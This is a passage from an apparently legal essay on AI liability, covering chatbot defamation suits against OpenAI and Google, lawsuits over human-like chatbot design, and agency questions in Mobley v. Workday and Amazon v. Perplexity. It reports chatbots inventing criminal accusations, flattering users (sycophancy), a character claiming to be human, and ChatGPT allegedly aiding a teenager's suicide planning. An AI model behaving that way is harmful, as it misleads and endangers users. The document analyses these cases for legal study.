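This part of the ruling rested on more than OpenAI's disclaimers, because Cason's reasonable reader also knew what Riehl knew. The law firm Benesch therefore describes it too broadly as a holding that the disclaimers defeated the claim. Someone who asks about a new neighbour and gets a plausible accusation may have seen the same disclaimers but have no particular reason to doubt the answer. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if disclaimers were enough, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless. The Munich judges rejected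 a similar argument, but they also found that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

Second, Cason found no evidence of fault. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others". Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes, since that rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. She noted that Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

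Walters also failed to prove actual malice, which he had to do because Cason considered him a public figure. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to avoid such errors industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this. On both negligence and malice, Cason considered whether the company was at fault, not what ChatGPT knew.

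Goldman worries that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. OpenAI would nearly always meet that standard, while a smaller company that did less might look negligent. This is a fair criticism of relying on industry practice, although Walters could have called an expert to argue that the whole industry was careless.

Finally, Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damages. The case would be much stronger for a plaintiff who lost a job because an employer believed ChatGPT, and *Walters* offers little guidance on how such a case would end.

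### What Google knew about Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist in Tennessee, says he repeatedly told Google about its mistakes. In 2023 its chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. After he complained publicly, a Google employee contacted him, but she later wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two notices to Google's legal department. His lawsuit concerns 22 later statements by Google's AI products, including claims that he had sexually assaulted women and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements are true. Starbuck had made similar allegations against Meta, which settled with him in August 2025.

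On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is reasonably conceivable. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide whether it can be. She declined to follow *Walters* because Judge Cason had decided that case after seeing evidence about the warnings and the reader, and Adams had no such evidence. Adams also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that readers believed the statement.

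Starbuck is a public figure for purposes of the motion, so he will eventually have to prove actual malice. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At a newspaper, those people might be the reporter and the editor. But presumably nobody at Google wrote or approved the sentences about Starbuck.

Starbuck's notices to Google may solve this problem for some of the statements. The list includes four occasions in August 2025 on which Google's AI products falsely placed him at the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. If he had already told Google that this was untrue, and the right people knew and did nothing, the repetition would be hard to excuse. The notices would help less with a new accusation that appeared afterwards. Google could know that a program invents stories about Starbuck without knowing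 that it will invent one about a shooting, though that knowledge might show recklessness.

Adams had not seen the notices, so she did not know which statements they mentioned. She also left open whether Google's lawyers were among the people responsible for its AI output, since such products are run by teams.

Starbuck's complaint also relies on some of the AI system's output about itself. He alleges that it "admitted" to giving 2,843,917 people false information about him, and to having an engineered bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the judge to trust a program that he says kept getting things wrong. Adams thought the program might be able to "review and understand its own programming and design" and might have described them accurately.

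This treats the output rather like an insider's confession. An employee who admits to a smear campaign may have been present when managers planned it. A language model ordinarily has no records of its developers' motives or of other users' conversations, and it can generate a precise-looking number without counting anything. Google's records would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them. Adams accepted the alleged admissions only for purposes of the motion and said the parties could revisit the question of malice after gathering evidence.

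### Lies and hallucinations

Starbuck accuses Google's AI of lying. When he sued, a Google spokesperson said that his claims mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard" that the company had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That cannot be a full answer, because the 22 statements in the lawsuit date from 2025. A liar knows the truth and hides it, while someone who hallucinates is sincerely mistaken and perhaps ill. "Lying" and "hallucinations" both describe the AI system's state of mind, but under American defamation law the relevant state of mind is that of people at Google.

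"Hallucination" also wrongly suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally sees something that is not there. A language model generates false sentences in the same way as true ones, by predicting likely words. When ChatGPT could not open the complaint, it generated text that looked like a summary of a complaint, and complaints often accuse a named person of taking money. OpenAI's lawyers more accurately described AI-generated content as "probabilistic and not always factual". The probability is the chance of one word following another, though a reader might take it for the chance that the accusation is true.

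The word can also make a preventable error sound like bad luck. The Munich judges noted that Google could have checked its overview against the pages it drew on, none of which connected the publisher with the companies in question. ChatGPT first responded that it could not open Riehl's link, and a product that reliably stopped there would not have accused Walters of anything.

But the term "hallucination" does not always favour AI companies. Walters's lawyers cited OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT hallucinates as evidence of fault, while OpenAI cited its efforts to reduce hallucination as evidence of care. To choose between these arguments, a judge has to know how often such errors occur and what the company could have done about them, neither of which can be learned from the word itself.

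### The programmer behind the trades

Judges had considered whose knowledge lay behind a program's output before anyone sued over a chatbot. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, allowed a trading firm called B2C2 to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. B2C2's software made the trades automatically, with no human trader watching. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about.

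In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal examined the knowledge of the programmer, Mr Boonen. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen thought when he wrote the software. The appeal judges also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who later learned of a fault and left the program running could not rely on his earlier innocence.

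Quoine lost. The judges found that Boonen did not have the necessary knowledge. According to the Asia Law Network, they also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the contracts. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's approach makes sense for B2C2's software. As RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains, such an algorithm generally does only what its programmer told it to do. Boonen had programmed it with a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether to use when it lacked market data, so a judge could ask him why he chose that price.

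Nobody at OpenAI chose the sentence accusing Walters. OpenAI's engineers trained ChatGPT on a huge amount of text, and ChatGPT later generated the sentence in response to a stranger's link. If a court had to find that a programmer knew the accusation was false, Walters would have lost even if the accusation had ended his career.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* distinguishes deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, from those that do not. But it matters more whether the developer knew what the program would output. Boonen's knowledge was useful to the court because he had decided on the price himself. A language model's developers do not know what it will output about Mark Walters until someone asks, even when its random choices are switched off and it can give the same answer every time.

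### Rules that do not require an intention

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention, companies could avoid liability by using AI programs, which do not have intentions as people do. They recommend objective standards, which either judge conduct by what a reasonable person would do or treat someone as intending a result whatever they actually had in mind. In a shorter version of the essay, they add that the programs are not themselves the responsible actors, and they would apply these standards to the people who design, deploy and use the programs.

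Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a landlord that a prospective tenant set fire to her last flat. The landlord believes it and turns her down. She is not a public figure, and nobody at the chatbot company has heard of her. Her chances depend heavily on what the law asks:

| Question | Answer in the tenant's case |
|---|---|
| Did a programmer know that the accusation was false? | No |
| Did the company know that its chatbot sometimes invents accusations? | Yes |
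| Did the company know about this accusation and let the chatbot repeat it? | Not the first time, but perhaps after she complains |
| Did the company take reasonable care to prevent such accusations? | It depends on what precautions were available |
| Did the company control the system that produced the accusation? | Yes |

The second question is close to the one Walters's lawyer wanted Cason to ask. Any company that runs a chatbot knows the chatbot makes mistakes, so this test would make companies liable for almost every false and damaging answer. As Cason pointed out, that is not a negligence standard.

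Asking what the company knew about a particular accusation is fairer to the company, and Starbuck's case may depend on it. But it would not help the tenant, who has already lost the flat by the time she learns why. Under a test based on control, which the Munich judges emphasised, she would not have to prove fault to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation, though German law would normally require fault before she could claim damages.

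Reasonable care is the best of these tests for the tenant's claim for damages, because it covers a first false statement without making the company pay for errors it could not reasonably have prevented. But she would need evidence of what reasonable care involves, which Walters did not provide. She might show, for instance, that a competitor's chatbot checks criminal accusations against a source before displaying them.

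An objective standard would help Starbuck much less. The Supreme Court derived the actual malice rule from the First Amendment, so a state court or legislature cannot replace it with a reasonable-care standard in cases brought by public figures. Starbuck has to prove that people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility that they were.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. Their proposal is more plausible for a program that pursues a goal over many steps than for one that gets a single answer wrong. It also would not fit the actual malice rule as Adams applied it, because Starbuck would still have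 to find the people at Google responsible for the statements and prove what they knew.

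## Human-like design as the alleged defect

Walters and Starbuck sued over false statements that chatbots generated about them. In another group of lawsuits, the injured person is usually the chatbot's user, often a teenager. The plaintiffs argue that a company made a program seem like a person and that someone was harmed by responding to it as one. They do not argue that the model really is like a person, and to win they need the likeness to be convincing but false.

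### What the plaintiffs complain of

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects to four human-like features of ChatGPT:

- It uses "I", which Florida says keeps users thinking of it as a "you" and never an "it".
- It generates text that imitates emotion, and describes itself as a friend.
- Since 2024 it has had a memory feature, on by default, that saves personal details and uses them in later conversations.
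- It flatters people and agrees with them, a tendency that engineers call sycophancy. Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT's answers were "yes" about ten times as often as "no".

Lawyers attach these features to four main claims. The third column gives Florida's allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show, roughly | Florida's allegation |
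|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Users do not expect a conversation to bring suggestions of self-harm or violence, or to make teenagers addicted |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about | OpenAI never warned users of those dangers |
| Negligence | The company took less than reasonable care, and this caused harm | OpenAI tested ChatGPT too little |
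| Consumer deception | The company's conduct would probably mislead a reasonable consumer | First-person pronouns and emotive language falsely present ChatGPT as having human characteristics |

Only the deception claim in this table alleges that human likeness is itself a wrong. In the design-defect claim, Florida mentions that OpenAI built ChatGPT for human-like conversation, but the first danger the state names is what ChatGPT's replies might suggest.

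Deception is hard to prove on these facts. A cash machine that displays "I am processing your request" deceives nobody, and most adults know that ChatGPT is software. Florida points to an experiment in which people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they did the real human. But those people did not know which of their two partners was the machine, and the researchers had told the model to play a human character. Florida's better argument is that someone who knows she is talking to a machine may still believe it is aware.

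### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had used Character.AI, an app on which people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become dependent on the app and fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that the conversations were often sexual and contributed to his death.

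On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the case proceed, dismissing only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

Character Technologies argued that product liability law does not apply to services or ideas. Conway agreed that courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that she nevertheless held the app to be a product where Garcia's claims concerned flaws in its design rather than the "ideas or expressions" users encountered in it. Her examples of possible defects included the lack of an age check and of a way to report problems. She also let Garcia pursue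 Google as a component maker because Google had allegedly helped build the underlying model into the app.

An age check is clearly part of the app's design, because it can keep a 14-year-old out without anyone reading a message. Memory is similar, since a company can switch it off. First-person talk and professed feelings are much harder to classify, because they consist of words. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) calls the line between design and expression illusory. That goes too far for age checks, but it is a serious objection to treating human-like talk as a design defect, because a company can't stop a character from professing love without changing what the character expresses.

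The deception claim did not depend on that line. Garcia alleged that the company promoted characters who insisted they were real people, and others labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". Goldman considers the characters' insistence to be part of the app's editorial content, and the labels to be more like gameplay than marketing. He is persuasive about a fictional queen who insists she is real, since staying in character is the point of the game. The label "Therapist" is different because a troubled teenager might rely on it when deciding whose advice to take.

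### The listener's right to hear a machine

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment barred every claim. The company relied on its users' right to receive speech, whatever the source, so it did not need to show that a chatbot has rights. It argued that damages or a court-ordered redesign would take that speech away from users. Calvert (2025) notes in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* that this approach lets a judge avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking.

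The argument has good support in precedent. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who might want to read it, not those of the foreign governments that sent it. The company also quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers", according to *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025).

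Courts have also refused for decades to hold publishers and broadcasters liable when someone reacts badly to words or images. In 1979 a federal judge in Florida rejected a claim that television violence had addicted a boy and led him to commit violence. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and that their interactivity does not change this. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that supported the company, drew on these cases in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE argued that the law would protect an interactive *Game of Thrones* story, or a conversation with an actor dressed as one of the characters, so it should protect the same exchange with a chatbot.

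FIRE's strongest argument is that if chatbot output were not speech, a government could forbid AI systems to criticize officials, or order companies to remove the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from their models' answers about history. Lawsuits could have a similar effect, because a company that had to pay for every bad reaction would allow only replies bland enough for its most sensitive user. Adults who want dark fiction or a frank conversation about grief could no longer get it from a chatbot.

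Garcia answered that speech requires someone who means to convey something, and that a language model has no intentions. Her lawyers cited a 1980s case about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners objected to paying for a business licence. The appeals court remarked that Blackie was not a "person" and that the Bill of Rights did not protect him. Character Technologies replied that this passage was a joke in a footnote and had nothing to do with listeners' rights. The company was right about the footnote, but Garcia could still point out that the propaganda, television programmes and video games in the company's precedents all had human authors.

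TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, added that copyright law does not protect material no human created, and that the First Amendment should not either. The comparison is weak because copyright and free speech cover different things. For example, the government cannot ban Shakespeare's plays even though they are out of copyright.

Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. Goldman replies that stringing words together is speech. His argument is stronger, since a chatbot's sentences convey information and stories to readers. But calling the output speech would not have ended the case, since a patient can sue a human therapist for malpractice even though the therapist also works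 with words.

Conway only declined to decide that the outputs are protected speech, but the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent Garcia, says the decision established that they are not.

Character Technologies, supported by FIRE, asked for permission to appeal the ruling immediately. No appeals court reviewed it, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

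Another federal court in Florida may have to take up the question. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her case tests the defence in a different setting because neither she nor her husband was the listener.

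### Raine and the nine states

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California state court. Adam had held long conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Florida repeats the main allegations in its own complaint. ChatGPT allegedly gave him practical help with his plans, discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene, and described their conversation as "the first place where someone actually sees you".

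That last sentence is an example of human-like design, because the word "someone" presents a program as a person who understands him. The practical help was dangerous because of its content, and would have been dangerous even if it had been written like an instruction manual.

In November 2025, OpenAI filed an answer to the lawsuit, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use, partly by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

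Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update that it released in late April 2025 and soon withdrew. The admission is good evidence that this version flattered users, but the update came after Adam's death, so it cannot explain his conversations. The earlier version may have flattered users too.

Florida has more direct evidence of flattery in the case of Allan Brooks, who came to believe during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had made a major mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. Separating the chatbot's manner from the content of its replies makes little sense in a case like this, because the delusion consisted largely of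 believing the praise.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them talking and make them dependent. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

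OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. Parental controls and break reminders may well help, but they don't make ChatGPT sound less like a person.

The states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). A state seeking a penalty for deception generally does not have to prove that the deception caused a particular death, so its task is easier than the Raines'. Florida has a harder task because it also seeks damages for negligence and defective design. There were no reported rulings on the substance of Raine or the nine states' suits by early December 2026. California courts have grouped many of the private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated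 proceeding.

### Would a less human-like chatbot have been safer?

A plaintiff who blames a chatbot's human-like design for an injury needs evidence that the injury probably would not have happened with a less human-like chatbot, or at least that the human likeness contributed substantially to it. Showing that the chatbot gave dangerous replies is not enough, because the same words on an anonymous web page might have done the same harm.

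Suppose researchers gave four versions of a chatbot to similar groups of vulnerable users. The table shows invented numbers of serious injuries per 100,000 users under two theories.

| Version | If only the content matters | If human likeness makes dangerous content more persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal, safe replies | 10 | 10 |
| Human-like, safe replies | 10 | 10 |
| Impersonal, dangerous replies | 50 | 20 |
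| Human-like, dangerous replies | 50 | 50 |

Under the first theory, removing the "I" and the professed affection would prevent no injuries. Under the second, it would prevent 30 of the 40 additional injuries, even though a human-like manner does no harm by itself. A plaintiff therefore needs to compare the last two rows, but no researcher could ethically run an experiment on teenagers at risk to make that comparison.

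Human likeness could also do harm indirectly, by keeping people in conversation longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If OpenAI's records showed that memory or a warmer tone made randomly chosen users talk longer, the Raines would have better evidence than any outside study is likely to provide.

The outside studies that Florida cites only partly support its theory. In a trial at the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Florida relies on the finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a short daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

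The randomized part of the trial does not help Florida much. A voice makes a chatbot more human-like, yet the voice versions initially seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, although this advantage shrank among heavy users. The trial does not clear OpenAI either, because it did not test a version without first-person talk, and a pleasant voice is not the same as flattery.

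Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, studied chatbots' replies instead of their effects on users. In a 2025 simulation, he presented chatbots with the problems of fictional teenagers. The chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact 90 per cent of the time, and a relationship with an older teacher 30 per cent of the time. These results are alarming, but they do not show what a real teenager would have done, or whether the same endorsement in an impersonal tone would have had less influence.

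### Laws that require a chatbot to be identified as a machine

Legislatures have acted without waiting for better evidence. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by their human-like features and their ability to sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot is not human. It must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. New York requires companies to notify users of all ages, and the European Union's AI Act has a more general disclosure rule, with an exception where the user is obviously dealing with an AI system.

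These laws should help people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human. They may do little for someone who knows it is a chatbot and is attached to it anyway, as readers can be to a character in a novel. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Character.AI displayed a small warning that everything its characters said was made up, and that Garcia called the warning ineffective.

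A clear notice that users are talking to an AI would help a company defend against a claim that it deceived them. It would help less against a design-defect claim, because American product liability law generally does not accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. A plaintiff would still have to show that a less human-like chatbot was feasible and would have been safer.

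## Acting: who answers for what an AI system does?

In the lawsuits over human-like design, chatbots allegedly caused harm through words that a person then acted on. An AI agent can cause a loss before anyone reads its output, because it carries out tasks by browsing, buying things or running code. If it places a ruinous order or breaks into another company's computers, a court has to decide whose act that was.

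### Two meanings of "agent"

Engineers call a program an agent if it takes actions towards a goal. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. A purchasing manager is an agent in this sense. She can sign contracts that bind her employer, owes the employer loyalty, and may have to pay damages if she exceeds her instructions. An AI agent might place the same orders, but it has no legal duties and no money to pay damages.

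The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, excludes software because section 1.04 requires agents and principals to be persons. Companies and governments count as persons, but only entities that can have rights and obligations qualify. The official commentary describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

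Laws on electronic contracts take the same view, although they use the confusing term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, applies the term to a program that initiates or responds to transactions without a human reviewing them. Two such programs can make a binding contract between their users even if no person knew about it. The drafters' commentary calls the program a tool of whoever uses it. But the drafters foresaw programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left judges room to adapt the definition.

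Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract made by an electronic agent is valid so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not explain when an action is attributable, which could matter a great deal if a program ignores its user's instructions.

Judges held companies to their computers' decisions long before these laws. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer denied that it was bound by a lapsed car policy that its computer had reinstated. The Tenth Circuit federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy and remarked that if a computer "does not think like a man, it is man's fault". The tribunal in *Moffatt* took a similar view of Air Canada's chatbot.

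If software is only a tool, a victim has to sue a person or company for its own conduct. Employers, by contrast, must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work even if they did nothing wrong themselves. If a warehouse worker carelessly drives a forklift into a visitor, the employer owes damages however well it trained the worker. If software is driving, there is no careless worker, so the visitor has to show that some company was careless or that the software was defective. Comparing software to a tool can therefore deny a victim damages that comparing it to an employee would allow. The objective standards that Ayres and Balkin recommend would narrow that gap.

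### Workday and the hiring manager

The first important American ruling on whether an AI vendor can be a legal agent came from a dispute over job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to handle applications, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

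In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday argued that it merely sold software and was not Mobley's prospective employer. But federal anti-discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on that basis when she ruled on a motion to dismiss in July 2024. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others, and Lin reasoned that the employers had handed over a traditional part of hiring. She wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

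Lin relied on a similarity of function, since Workday's software allegedly screened applicants as a hiring manager does. She did not have to find that the software forms opinions of people or dislikes any of them. She treated Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages, as the agent and did not give the software that status, so her ruling is compatible with the Restatement's view of programs as instruments.

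Her reasoning also needs a limit, since almost any office software plays some part in hiring. An employer could sort applicants by age in a spreadsheet, and nobody would call the spreadsheet's maker the employer's agent. Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's own criteria by rote from software that takes part in the decision. That distinction is sensible in clear cases but difficult to apply when an employer chooses the criteria and the vendor's model rates how well each applicant meets them.

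The judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. A court can therefore decide these claims without deciding whether a program can be prejudiced. Suppose the software recommends 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 1,000 Black applicants. The rates are 30 and 18 per cent, a ratio of 0.6. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The company can still defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business.

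The case is now mostly about whether applicants may sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday in June 2026. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of people. The hearing on the collective is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

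Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined.

The comparison with a hiring manager also bears on these arguments. Applicants would have a common grievance if one manager had screened them for hundreds of employers and applied the same habits everywhere, but not if hundreds of managers had each used the same brand of filing cabinet. Workday's evidence about configuration suggests something closer to the filing cabinets. But customers may have changed the settings without changing the part of the model that allegedly disadvantages older people, and the plaintiffs would need evidence about that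 part.

### Does a shopping agent enter the shop?

Lin looked at the work that software did for employers, while the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon v. Perplexity* looked at which computer contacted which. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which users can tell to find and buy products on Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

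Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Amazon's customers are allowed to log in to their own accounts, so the dispute was about whether Perplexity was also accessing the accounts.

Judge Maxine Chesney thought it probably was. In March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company had used people's Facebook accounts with their permission but against Facebook's wishes. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was not enough. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then turns up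 at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may refuse to let the borrower in, even with the friend's permission.

At the June hearing of Perplexity's appeal, Judge Eric Tung returned to the comparison with a key. He suggested that the user might be giving the key to Perplexity, which then entered Amazon's computers, and said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", Stockopedia reported. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity had itself described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

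On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction without choosing between these analogies. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". "Whoever" in the statute means a person, so the Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon.

That still left two candidates, the user and Perplexity, since both have a hand in what the Assistant does. The process works as follows:

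1. The user tells the Assistant what to find or buy.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser, on the user's own computer, sends the request to Amazon.

The panel thought that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. It also invoked the rule of lenity, under which judges interpret unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. If using the Assistant counted as hacking, Amazon's own customers might be committing crimes.

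The outcome therefore depended only partly on calling the Assistant a tool. It also depended on the fourth step, which would have come out the same way for a human helper. Suppose Perplexity paid people to look at the screenshots and write back "click the second result". The requests would still come from the user's computer. If those people logged in from their own computers after Amazon had told them to stay out, they would look much more like the defendant in *Power Ventures*. The ruling gives engineers a reason to route requests through the user's machine, and Ropes & Gray advises AI companies accordingly. It is much less clear whether a shop should care which machine sends the request.

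Lawyers have read the decision cautiously. The panel wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. It added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Kieran McCarthy welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Eric Goldman, commenting on the same post, worried that if customers are the ones accessing the site, they may also be the ones breaking its rules, since few people check the terms of every website they visit. He also expects judges to examine how much each AI company helps its users, and to treat the company as the legally relevant actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line".

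Amazon can't use hacking law to keep this AI agent out, at least on the facts the panel had, but that doesn't give agents a general right to go wherever their users may go. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If the contradiction concerns which computers contacted Amazon, the trial judge may have reason to reach a different result on better evidence.

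Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent. A spokesperson compared such products to food delivery apps, which the spokesperson said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This comparison seems to suit Amazon better than the one to an efficient human shopper. A restaurant may well have reasons to refuse a company that brings it thousands of orders and stands between it and its customers, while a shop rarely turns away a person buying groceries for a friend.

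### Who copies the lyrics?

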